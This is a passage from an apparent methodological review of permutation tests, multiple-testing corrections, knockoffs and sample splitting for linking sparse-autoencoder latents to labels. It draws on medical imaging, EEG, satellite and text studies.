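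The real score was 29 standard deviations above the shuffled average, but its p-value was 0.0099, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. The p-value would have been the same if the real score had barely exceeded the highest shuffled score. A study that needs a smaller p-value, for example to correct for thousands of tests, has to run more shuffles.

More shuffles also make the p-value steadier. Suppose the p-value over all possible arrangements is 0.05. An estimate from 100 random shuffles has a standard error of about 0.02, so two researchers with the same data could easily get 0.03 and 0.07. With 10,000 shuffles the standard error is about 0.002.

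Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof. The formula is valid if the allowed shuffles form a group, which means that leaving the labels unchanged counts as a shuffle, every shuffle has an allowed reverse, and doing two in a row gives another allowed shuffle. Keeping only balanced shuffles, in which half the patients newly labelled as diseased really have the disease, breaks this condition because leaving the labels unchanged is not a balanced shuffle. Researchers might choose balanced shuffles because they remove the real difference most thoroughly, but their scores are too close to zero, so the real score looks more unusual than it is. Discarding shuffles that happen to resemble the real labels causes the same problem.

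### Shuffling patients, not scans

The test also requires exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis were true, shuffling the labels would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Patients drawn independently from one population meet this requirement, but several scans of the same patient usually don't, because they look alike and, for a lasting condition such as cirrhosis, share a label. Shuffling the labels scan by scan gives one patient's scans different labels, which creates datasets that could never have occurred.

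If each of the six patients from the earlier example had several scans, all with the same activation, the extra scans would add no information about the link with the disease. But the p-value would fall sharply if the researcher shuffled scans instead of patients.

| Scans per patient | Ways to arrange the scans' labels | p, shuffling scans | p, shuffling patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
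| 2 | 924 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2,704,156 | 0.00025 | 0.10 |

Real scans of one patient are similar but not identical. If each patient has m scans with the same label, and the activations on any two of those scans have correlation ρ, shuffling scans underestimates the variance of the difference in means by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four scans per patient and a correlation of 0.8, a test meant to give 5 per cent false positives would give about 29 per cent. The CT collection has 1.4 scans per patient on average, so the same correlation would give about 9 per cent, or more if a few patients have many scans.

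The same mistake, known as pseudoreplication, occurs with ordinary tests. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes a test of whether two rats, each measured ten times, come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives p = 0.00000027. The correct analysis, with the two rats as the sample, gives p = 0.287. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* makes the same point about single-cell data, where the independent units are the biological samples rather than the cells.

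The remedy depends on whether the label can change within a patient. If it can't, the researcher shuffles the labels among patients and gives each patient's new label to all of that patient's scans. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) includes a proof that this kind of scheme is exact. If the label changes, as between seizure and non-seizure pieces of one child's EEG, the researcher can shuffle within each patient. The CT labels change for some patients but not others. A patient scanned six years and again two years before a diagnosis is labeled "no" for the first scan and "yes" for the second, because only diagnoses one to four years after a scan count. One solution is to swap whole sequences of labels between patients with the same number of scans.

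Zare used both schemes. For seizures, shuffling labels within each child gave a null distribution with a standard deviation of 0.010. For Alzheimer's disease versus frontotemporal dementia, Zare shuffled the diagnoses among 59 people, one per person, and the standard deviation was 0.106. REVE's AUROC on that task was 0.670, which is 1.4 standard deviations above the shuffled average (p = 0.099). If Zare had shuffled thousands of EEG pieces as though they came from separate people, the null distribution would have been far narrower, and the result might well have seemed conclusive.

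Even within a patient, the labels may not be exchangeable. Winkler and colleagues note this problem in series of brain scans, where measurements close together in time are correlated. Neighbouring pieces of EEG are also alike, and seizures last longer than four seconds, so Zare's null distribution for seizures is probably too narrow. This is unlikely to change the conclusion, because the gap is 29 standard deviations.

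Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, measured the errors caused by ignoring such structure. They simulated 36 people in nine families, with no true link between the two variables. At a nominal 5 per cent, free shuffling gave up to 10.4 per cent false positives, while shuffling that respected the families gave 5.0 per cent. Free shuffling was valid unless relatives resembled each other in both variables. They then looked for links between body size and the brain's cortex in about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. After correction for testing the whole cortex, free shuffling found four small significant regions, but none remained significant when the shuffles respected the families.

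Restricted shuffling reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real link. In one simulation, with 15 observations in five blocks of three, moving only whole blocks left 120 possible arrangements instead of 1.3 trillion. The p-value could therefore not fall much below 1/120, however many shuffles were run. Power fell from 45 to 38 per cent, even though the observations were independent. With the family structure of 518 real people, power fell by only about one percentage point.

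Shuffling by patient can also reveal when a classifier has learned to recognise individuals. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings. They deliberately put recordings from the same person in both the training and test sets, a practice that an earlier review had found in 28 of 62 papers. They then shuffled the diagnoses among people, keeping each person's recordings together. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROC under shuffled labels averaged 0.95, and the real score fell in the middle of the shuffled ones. Comparing the real score with 0.5 would have been misleading, because the classifier had learned to match each voice to its label. This problem doesn't affect the score of one latent chosen in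 advance, because that score involves no training on labels, but it can affect any classifier that combines several latents.

### Shuffling within hospitals and across land

Patients from different hospitals may not be exchangeable either. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, and encoders easily pick up differences between datasets. Zare trained classifiers to identify which of two EEG datasets a recording came from, and the classifiers separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.000) with embeddings from each of the five encoders tested. The datasets differed in equipment, processing, population and diagnoses, so the experiment can't show which of these differences the encoders had captured.

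Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients, and 30 per cent of A's patients and 10 per cent of B's have a disease. A latent responds to A's scanner and is active in half of A's patients and a tenth of B's, whether or not they are ill. Across both hospitals, the latent is active in 160 of the 400 patients with the disease (40 per cent) and 440 of the 1,600 without it (27.5 per cent). Shuffling the disease labels freely across all 2,000 patients would give a p-value of around one in a million. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each hospital, A keeps its 300 cases and B its 100. The difference in activation rates after shuffling then averages 12.5 percentage points, the same as in the real data, so the apparent link between the latent and the disease disappears.

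*Resting-state connectivity stratifies premanifest Huntington's disease by longitudinal cognitive decline rate*, a brain imaging study, takes this approach, shuffling labels 100,000 times within each site. The same method works for scanners, or for any other grouping that leaves both cases and controls in most groups. It accounts only for the grouping the researcher used, and a continuous confounder such as age requires adjustment.

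Neighbouring pixels in satellite images tend to show the same field or forest. Benson and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, each pixel covering 10 metres. For two of their SAE types, only 23 to 32 per cent of the variance in the latents' activations occurred at distances shorter than the 640-metre width of a patch. The rest was between places further apart, so the 4,096 pixels in a patch amount to far fewer than 4,096 independent observations. Benson and colleagues also measured each latent's correlation length, the distance at which the correlation between its activations falls to about 0.37.

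This gives a rough guide to block size. Blocks should be several correlation lengths across, so that values in one block are only weakly related to those in the next. The researcher then moves each block's land-cover map as a whole to another block, which preserves the shapes of the fields and forests but breaks their connection with the activations. A latent that varies over whole climate zones may need blocks so large that only a few fit on a continent, and then even millions of pixels can provide very little evidence of a link.

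### What to repeat inside each shuffle

A shuffled score must come from the same procedure as the real one. If the researcher used the labels to make a choice, they must make the choice again with each set of shuffled labels.

Suppose a researcher compares 343 image latents with a liver cancer diagnosis, picks the best and tests it as if it had been chosen in advance. If the latents were independent and none had a real link to the diagnosis, the smallest of the 343 p-values would average about 0.003. To account for the search, the researcher can pick the best latent again after every shuffle and compare the best score from the real labels with the best scores from the shuffled ones. This is the maximum-statistic method. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the latent using half the patients and test it on the other half.

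Each shuffle should also repeat less obvious choices, such as tuning the activation level above which a latent counts as "on", or deciding after seeing the data whether to look for higher or lower activations in patients. In its analysis of brain scans, *Prediction of post-earthquake depressive and anxiety symptoms* correctly repeats both feature selection and classifier training in each of 1,000 shuffles. *Cross-Scale Convergence in Epigenetic Gene Regulation* recommends also refitting any model that adjusts for other variables. Random steps should stay the same where possible. *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing* uses the same training and test split for the real and shuffled labels, so that only the labels differ.

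Steps that don't use the labels, including training the SAE, don't have to be repeated for each shuffle. This avoids training 1,000 SAEs for one test, which would take a lot of compute. Merlin is an exception because it was trained on diagnosis codes. Strictly, a test on Merlin's own training scans would require retraining Merlin for every shuffle.

### Shuffling annotations among latents

Some studies shuffle facts about the latents rather than about the inputs. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) fitted SAEs to two foundation models of gene activity in single cells. To annotate a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and searched biological databases for processes that included more of these genes than expected by chance. A latent could receive several terms, such as "DNA replication", or none.

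In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off one latent at a time and recorded which latents in later layers changed. Among the connected pairs in which both latents were annotated, 50.9 to 68.5 per cent shared at least one term, depending on the model and data. Some overlap is inevitable because many terms are broad. To estimate how much, Kendiukhov shuffled the sets of terms among the latents in each layer 500 times, after which 8.5 to 23.4 per cent of the pairs shared a term. The reported p-value, below 0.002, is the lowest that 500 shuffles allow.

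This null hypothesis is that it doesn't matter which latent in a layer has which set of terms. Rejecting it shows that connected latents tend to have related annotations. It doesn't show that a latent is linked to any property of the cells, or that the result would hold in cells from other people, because the cells stay fixed throughout. Here the latents have to be exchangeable, which is doubtful when several of them respond to overlapping sets of genes. *Cross-Scale Convergence in Epigenetic Gene Regulation* warns that shuffling features such as genes destroys the correlations between them and makes results look too strong, a concern that also applies to latents. It recommends shuffling samples instead.

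The choice of latents also inflated the result. Kendiukhov had picked the latents to switch off partly because they had many annotations, and a latent with many terms will share one with almost any other latent. Shuffling gave these latents typical sets of terms, so the comparison was probably unfair. When Kendiukhov drew 20 latents at random from those with adequate annotations, the share of connected pairs with a common term fell from 52.4 per cent to 21.5 per cent in one draw and 26.3 per cent in another. These shares were still 2.5 to 3.1 times the shuffled rate, so the link between connections and annotations appears to be real but much weaker than it looked in the first comparison.

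### What a small p-value leaves open

If the test shuffles the right unit, a small p-value shows that the link between a latent and a label is unlikely to be a coincidence. A large p-value doesn't show that the two are unrelated. With the 59 people in Zare's dementia comparison, the test could easily miss even a moderately strong link.

The permutation test doesn't show that the link depends on anything the encoder or the SAE learned. Zare used another encoder, BIOT, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. BIOT's AUROC was 0.836, and none of 100 label shuffles scored as high. The same network with random weights scored 0.835. The embeddings clearly carried information about the disease, but BIOT's pretraining had added almost nothing. Training an SAE's dictionary could also add almost nothing, and the test wouldn't detect this because the dictionary stays fixed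 in every shuffle.

A small p-value also does not rule out a confounder, such as the cirrhosis that can link abdominal fluid to liver cancer. Shuffling the labels breaks both kinds of link, so the real score stands out from the shuffled scores whether the link is direct or indirect.

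## Correcting for thousands of tests

A permutation test gives a p-value for one latent and one label. Holland and colleagues tested each of 4,285 latents from images, reports and laboratory results against 141 diagnoses, for a total of 604,185 tests. If no latent were linked to any diagnosis, about 30,200 tests would still have p-values below 0.05.

Even when some of the links are real, the tests can find more false links than real ones. Carlson gives the example of an experiment that measures 10,000 latents in people's written answers, where the treatment affects only 100. Even if the tests detect all 100, 5 per cent of the other 9,900 will also pass. Those 495 false discoveries make up 83 per cent of the 595 results.

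### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. With 100 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and no real links, the FWER is 99.4 per cent. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5 per cent by using a threshold of 0.05/m for each of m tests. This works because the chance of at least one false discovery can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is at most 0.05. The limit holds however the tests depend on one another. But if many latents respond to nearly the same thing, their false discoveries tend to occur together, and the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

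The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false. A researcher who plans to follow up 100 candidates may accept five false ones in exchange for finding more real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of i × q/m, where q is the FDR the researcher will accept. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and counts it and every smaller one as a discovery.

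The table below applies both corrections to ten latents tested against one diagnosis, with q = 0.05.

| Rank (i) | p-value | i × 0.05/10 | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | discovery | discovery |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | discovery | discovery |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | – | discovery |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | – | discovery |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | – | discovery |
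| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.035 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | – | – |

Without correction, six latents would pass. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the fourth latent, even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fifth p-value is below its threshold. The procedure limits the estimated share of false discoveries. With a cut-off of 0.023, ten latents with no link would produce an average of 0.23 p-values at or below the cut-off. Five latents have p-values that small, so the estimated share is 0.23/5, or 4.6 per cent. A cut-off of 0.041 would raise it to 0.41/6, or 6.8 per cent, which is too high.

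The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, so any single list can contain a larger share of false discoveries. Duplicate latents also make the FDR less informative. For example, a list might contain 95 latents that all respond to abdominal fluid and have a real link to a diagnosis, plus five whose links are false. Only 5 per cent of the discoveries are false, but those five may be the only ones that looked new.

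The standard proof of the procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Carlson considers this implausible for SAE latents, which can depend on one another in complicated ways. A version that holds under any dependence divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 604,185 tests this sum is about 13.9, which removes much of the advantage over Bonferroni.

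### The largest score in each shuffle

Shuffling can account for the dependence without assuming anything about its form. The maximum-statistic method compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffle, and it can also give every other latent a corrected p-value. The formula is still (b + 1)/(B + 1), but b is now the number of shuffles whose highest score across all latents is at least as high as that latent's real score.

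If a latent has a corrected p-value of 0.05 or less, even the highest score among all the latents would rarely be that high by chance. The method controls the FWER, provided that the latents with no link to the label are unrelated to it jointly, not just individually.

Each shuffle moves the labels but leaves every patient's activations together, so latents that overlap still overlap. Suppose 1,000 latents consist of ten groups of 100 identical copies, with the groups independent of one another. Bonferroni gives a threshold of 0.00005, but only ten of the tests are distinct, so a threshold of about 0.005 would be enough. The largest of the 1,000 shuffled scores is always the largest of ten distinct values, so the maximum-statistic method gives the right threshold without anyone identifying the groups.

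*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* applies the method to the internal activations of a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, rather than to dataset embeddings. The researchers gave the model 20 open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as how to change a tyre, and collected 100 answers to each. For about 32,000 latents, they averaged each latent's activation over each answer. They then compared 1,633 answers to the open-ended questions that contained certain philosophical words with 1,994 practical answers. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, was between 0.60 and 3.34 in 95 per cent of cases, and never reached 31.55. The corrected p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

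The same shuffles can test the other latents. The latent with a difference of 31.55 ranked only fifteenth on the researchers' main measure, which combines two standardised comparisons. The top-ranked latent had a difference of 11.87, still more than three times the upper end of the shuffled range.

But the researchers shuffled individual answers, and 100 answers to one question resemble each other much more than answers to different questions do. This makes the differences they got after shuffling too small, for the same reason that shuffling scans instead of patients does. The null hypothesis was also easy to reject, because they had chosen one group of answers for its philosophical vocabulary, while the other was about soup, engines and tyres. The result illustrates the method more than it reveals anything surprising about the latents.

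The scores of different latents must be comparable. If one latent's activations range up to 50 and another's up to 1, the first will nearly always supply the largest shuffled difference, and the second can't exceed it even with a perfect link to the label. Carlson notes a similar imbalance for latents recorded as on or off, since the more common ones vary more. He corrects for this by dividing each latent's score by its estimated standard error. Scores can also be converted to ranks among each latent's own shuffled scores, but this needs many more shuffles.

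### 604,185 tests on CT patients

Holland and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction. For each pair, they fitted a logistic regression, in which the log odds of a later diagnosis are a linear function of the latent's activation. This gives an odds ratio per standard deviation of activation, so a ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of the diagnosis are 50 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation. They kept pairs with a ratio above 1 and a p-value of at most 0.05/604,185, or 8.28 × 10⁻⁸.

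This left 4,463 associations, which involved 397 of the 4,285 latents.

| Data | Tests | Associations | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 467,415 | 858 | 0.18% |
| Images | 48,363 | 2,251 | 4.65% |
| Laboratory results | 88,407 | 1,354 | 1.53% |
| All | 604,185 | 4,463 | 0.74% |

Reports supplied 77 per cent of the tests but only 19 per cent of the associations. Testing the images alone would have given a threshold of 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, 12.5 times more lenient. Adding a large set of latents with few real links therefore makes every other link harder to detect. Researchers should decide which tests to correct together before seeing the results, or they could regroup the tests until an association they favour passes the threshold.

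The 4,463 associations represent far fewer separate findings. One image latent, the "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", accounted for 96 associations, and three laboratory latents, for low blood cell counts, impaired bile flow and raised blood urea, accounted for 89, 87 and 76. Many of the diagnoses, such as the stages and complications of kidney disease, also occur together. The number of associations therefore reflects how ill these patients were more than how many different signs the SAEs found.

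Holland and colleagues calculated their p-values with the Wald test, which divides the regression coefficient by its standard error and compares the result with a normal curve. The smallest p-value a plain permutation test can produce with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 12.1 million shuffles, even if no shuffled score matched the real one. A single match would double the number needed. Scoring all 604,185 pairs in each of the 12.1 million shuffles would produce about 7 trillion scores.

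The Wald test's formula needs no shuffling, but it can be badly wrong for rare latents and rare diagnoses. Suppose a latent is active on 75 of 15,331 scans, always at the same strength, and 100 of the scans precede a certain diagnosis. The expected number of scans with both is about 0.5 by chance. If six scans have both, the Wald test gives p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, well below the threshold. But shuffling the labels would produce six or more such scans about once in 108,000 tries. That is a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁶, more than 100 times the threshold. This error matters most for the report latents, which are active on relatively few scans.

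The maximum-statistic method would need far fewer shuffles. It compares each real score with the best of the 604,185 scores from each shuffle. This comparison already corrects for the number of tests, so 1,000 shuffles are enough to test at the 5 per cent level. In the CT study, each shuffle would give every patient the complete set of 141 labels from another patient with the same number of scans. This would preserve the correlations among the diagnoses and among the latents.

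### How well the associations replicated

The researchers then retested the associations on patients whose data had not been used to find them. They kept Merlin, the SAEs and the list of 4,463 pairs fixed, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5 per cent in each new group. An association replicated if it passed and its odds ratio was again above 1.

| New patients | Patients | Scans per patient | Associations retested | Replicated |
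|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 3,667 | 1.4 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 1.5 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 2.3 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

The Mayo Clinic figure excludes laboratory latents, because fewer than a third of the scans there had any laboratory results.

These rates are far above chance. At the original hospital, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off was a p-value of 0.0346. A false association would pass it in the right direction about 1.7 per cent of the time, so about 77 of the 4,463 would replicate if all were false.

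An association that fails to replicate isn't necessarily false. The community hospital had nearly five times as many patients as the new group from the original hospital, which probably explains its higher replication rate, since weak associations are easier to detect in a larger group. Differences in record-keeping also affect replication. A report latent for metastatic cancer had 32 associations, of which 25 replicated at the original hospital, 26 at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues think differences in how hospitals assign diagnosis codes are the likely cause.

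Replication also gives a better estimate of an association's strength. Associations that pass a very strict threshold often do so partly by chance, so their first odds ratios tend to be too high. A report latent for a scarred liver and swollen veins initially predicted liver cancer with an odds ratio of 2.45. In new groups of patients, the ratio was 2.55 at the same hospital, 1.73 at the community hospital and 1.64 at the Mayo Clinic. The association replicated in all three groups, but the lower ratios at the other two hospitals suggest that 2.45 is too high for patients elsewhere. Chance could explain the lower ratios, but so could differences in patients and reporting habits.

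The same tests run on patients' past diagnosis codes instead of latents produced 15,274 associations, over three times as many. Only 49.1 per cent of these replicated at the original hospital and 63.9 per cent at the community hospital, whereas the latents' associations were more repeatable. The latents also had a higher median odds ratio, 1.45 compared with 1.33, and larger effects are easier to replicate.

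For each of 21 diagnoses, they also chose ten latents and compared them with up to ten of the best-performing published risk markers. Among new patients from the original and community hospitals combined, 64.8 per cent of the latents' associations replicated, compared with 41.2 per cent of the markers'. The p-value for this difference, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, was calculated as if the associations were independent. Many of them share patients, latents or related diagnoses, so the p-value overstates the evidence for the difference.

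### Repeated patients and preselected diagnoses

The association tests treat each scan as independent, although patients at the original hospital had 1.4 scans on average. If two scans of the same patient have the same label and their activations have a correlation of 0.8, the coefficient's variance is about 1.3 times what the formula assumes. The threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a coefficient 5.36 standard errors from zero, but with the larger variance the same coefficient is only 4.68 standard errors from zero. Across 604,185 tests with no real links, about 0.9 false associations with an odds ratio above 1 would pass on average, instead of the intended 0.025.

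The correction therefore no longer guarantees a 5 per cent FWER, but a single false association among 4,463 would do little harm. The number of false associations rises quickly if a few patients have many scans. If the variance is twice what the formula assumes, about 45 would pass, which is still only 1 per cent of the list. These would probably be concentrated among rare latents that depend on a few frequently scanned patients.

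Replication only partly solves this, because Holland and colleagues treated scans as independent in the new groups too. The problem is largest at the Mayo Clinic, where patients had 2.3 scans on average. With the same correlation of 0.8, a false association would replicate there about 6 per cent of the time instead of 1.2 per cent. If all 3,109 associations were false, about 180 would replicate, but 1,701 did. So repeated scans can't explain the overall result, but they make it harder to trust a particular association that only just passed. Using one scan per patient, or standard errors that allow for repeated patients, would remove the problem with little extra work.

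The choice of diagnoses is another weak point. The researchers ranked 1,278 diagnoses by how well the embeddings predicted each one at the original hospital, kept the top 150, and removed nine that weren't clear diseases. If they had ranked and tested on the same patients, a diagnosis that matched the embeddings by luck would have been more likely to enter the study and then to produce associations. Dividing 0.05 by 604,185 doesn't account for the discarded diagnoses. Counting all 1,278 would give 5,476,230 tests and a threshold of 9.1 × 10⁻⁹, about nine times stricter, and the correction would be valid however the diagnoses were chosen.

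The actual bias is probably smaller. The researchers scored the predictions on their validation patients, and they label the association thresholds as coming from the training patients. If those labels are right, a coincidence among the training patients could have affected the choice only if it recurred in the validation patients.

Replication deals with this problem well, because the patients in the new groups had no influence on which diagnoses the researchers chose. But the replication rates apply only to diagnoses that were unusually easy to predict, and the rate for the other 1,137 could be much lower. Replication also cannot remove a confounder present at every hospital, such as the severe illness that a drain latent may reflect.

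### Allowing a few false discoveries

Controlling the FWER means limiting the chance of even one false discovery, which is a strict standard for a study meant to generate ideas. Carlson instead controls the k-FWER, the probability of making k or more false discoveries, which equals the ordinary FWER when k = 1. With k = 5 and a level of 5 per cent, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the list contains five or more false discoveries.

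His method resembles the maximum-statistic method but uses the k-th largest score, and it simulates chance with random multipliers instead of shuffling. In each round, every participant gets a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The method subtracts each latent's average from its values, multiplies all of a participant's values by that participant's number, and adds up the results over participants. This gives a simulated score for every latent, with roughly the same correlations as the real scores. After many rounds, the 95th percentile of the k-th largest simulated score becomes the threshold. If at least k latents pass, the method can set some of them aside and calculate a lower threshold for the rest. Because it works with estimated coefficients, it can handle regressions that adjust for other variables, where shuffling is less straightforward.

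Carlson applied it to written answers from published experiments. In one, some participants had read an expert's explanation that inflation came from pent-up demand. In another, some had read a news article about inflation. In a third, participants explained why someone had joined a campaign against cutting police budgets, and the treatment was whether that person had read an article supporting the campaign before joining.

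| Experiment | Participants | Latents tested | Bonferroni | FWER (k = 1) | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| News article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Police budgets | 879 | 4,697 | not given | 5 | 15 |

Accounting for the correlation between latents added only nine discoveries to Bonferroni's 97 in the first experiment and none in the second. Allowing up to four false discoveries (k = 5) added far more. In the news article experiment, the three discoveries at k = 1 were trivial, such as the word "a" before "result", while the 17 at k = 5 included mentions of supply, demand and labour shortages.

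A given k is stricter for a long list of discoveries than for a short one. Four false discoveries would be 2.5 per cent of a list of 162 but 24 per cent of a list of 17. If a study with k = 5 found only four latents, they could all be false without breaking the guarantee. Researchers have to choose k before seeing the results, or report a fixed set of values such as 1, 5 and 10. Carlson suggests giving the smallest k at which each discovery appears, so that readers can see which ones depend on a larger k.

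He also shows how to limit the share of false discoveries instead of their number. Starting from R discoveries at a given k, a researcher adds the next q latents in order of score, as long as (k − 1 + q)/(R + q) stays at or below the chosen limit. This ratio is the worst-case share, with k − 1 of the original discoveries and all the added latents false. With 162 discoveries, k = 5 and a limit of 10 per cent, the researcher can add 13 latents. With 17 discoveries and the same k and limit, four false ones would exceed 10 per cent, so the procedure returns no discoveries.

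The guarantees hold only in large samples and for small k. The theory allows far more latents than participants, but it describes what happens as both numbers grow and gives no minimum sample size. This is a concern for an experiment on writing with ChatGPT, where Carlson reports 128 discoveries from 138 participants. He suggests a placebo test, in which the researcher randomly assigns participants to fake treatment groups and counts the discoveries, all of which must be false. In the police budget experiment, he could raise k above 1,700 before the placebo test produced more false discoveries than the method allows. A placebo test is close to shuffling the labels, so shuffling remains useful even when the thresholds come from a formula.

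### Knockoffs

The tests so far apply to each latent separately. If one latent responds to a scarred liver and another to the fluid that the scarring causes, both can pass because both are linked to liver cancer. Knockoffs test whether a latent still adds information about the label when all the other latents are known.

The method gives each latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, and checks whether the original is more useful than its copy for predicting the label. Swapping any latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and copies unchanged, and the copies must contain no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is then equally likely to do better or worse than its copy.

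Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 latents. Making the copies requires estimating how the latents vary together, which is difficult with more latents than sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicted the label from the 512 latents and their copies. A latent's score W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.

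Latents that add nothing should have positive and negative values of W equally often, so the negative side shows how many false discoveries to expect on the positive side. For a target FDR of q, the threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. At most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or below, because the formula adds one to that count before dividing by 129, and 12/129 is 9.3 per cent while 13/129 is over the 10 per cent limit. The added one also means that a study with q = 0.1 must select at least ten latents or none, so the method is unsuitable for finding one or two rare signs.

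The guarantee holds only if the copies imitate the latents properly, which is doubtful here. Enkhbayar generated them as though the latents followed a joint normal distribution, although the paper says the approach doesn't assume normality. SAE activations are far from normal. The third-ranked latent was active on only 5.2 per cent of sentences, so most of its real values are exactly zero, while the values of a copy made this way almost never are. Swapping the two would be easy to notice, which breaks the first condition. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure would show whether it still selects latents when there is nothing to find, but the paper doesn't include this check.

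Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75 per cent do not. The second part doesn't follow, because the regression may have missed weak links, and if two latents carry nearly the same information, neither may add much once the other is known. Enkhbayar also points out that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but selecting latents for a high W guarantees much of that gap. Testing the 129 selected latents on new sentences would be more convincing.

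### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

The corrections above all require a full count of the tests, or a procedure that can be repeated exactly. Discovery often involves choices that nobody can count, such as looking through images and picking the latents that seem medically interesting. Sample splitting allows for such choices because the researcher uses one part of the data to choose latents in any way, then tests only those latents on the rest. If the researcher tests ten latents, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, even if they looked through thousands to choose them. The split has to be by patient, and the researcher can't choose again after seeing the test results.

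This separation matters because *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the outcome, such as clicks on a headline, to choose which latents a language model will turn into hypotheses. An ordinary p-value on the same headlines would therefore be too small. The paper chooses latents with a regression whose L1 penalty sets most of their coefficients to zero. On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods tested.

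The final test concerns the description rather than the latent, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in its average between texts where the latent is active and texts where it isn't. The corresponding difference for texts that do and don't fit the description can't be lower than S − δ, where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the latent or without the concept)

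Precision and recall measure how closely the texts that match the description overlap with those that activate the latent. Suppose headlines that activate the latent have a click rate 10 percentage points higher than other headlines, and both the latent and the concept occur in 2 per cent of headlines. If precision and recall are both 0.95, δ is about 0.05, and the description must retain a difference of at least 5 points. If both are 0.8, δ is about 0.20, and the result no longer guarantees any difference. A fairly good description could therefore fail to retain the association with clicks, which is a reason to test it on new texts.

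The main drawback of splitting the data is lower statistical power. Suppose one of 343 image latents has a real link to a diagnosis, strong enough that its estimate averages four standard errors from zero in the full data, and the other 342 have no link and are independent. Testing all of them on all the patients with a Bonferroni correction would detect the link about 58 per cent of the time. Choosing the best latent on half the patients and testing it on the other half would detect it only about 31 per cent of the time, because the linked latent often doesn't rank first. Testing the ten best on the other half raises this to about 38 per cent. When the search is a fixed list of tests, correcting for all of them is usually better than splitting the data.

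Splitting one dataset also leaves the same confounders in both halves. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites the finding that mentions of national parks predict a US politician's party, because public land is unevenly spread across the states. This link would be as likely to pass a test on the second half of the speeches as on the first. The paper changes the selection step to compare texts within groups the researcher names, such as speeches on the same policy area, and give small groups more weight.

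Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial collections of bill summaries in which they knew the true differences. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the two sets being compared, their method scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering those differences, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary selection step. The method works only if the difference has the same direction in every group. When the direction reversed between groups, they needed a version that estimates a separate effect for each group.

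## Random dictionaries and untrained encoders as controls

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a latent's link to a diagnosis depends on training the SAE or the encoder. If an embedding contains information about a disease, most directions in it, including random ones, contain some of that information.

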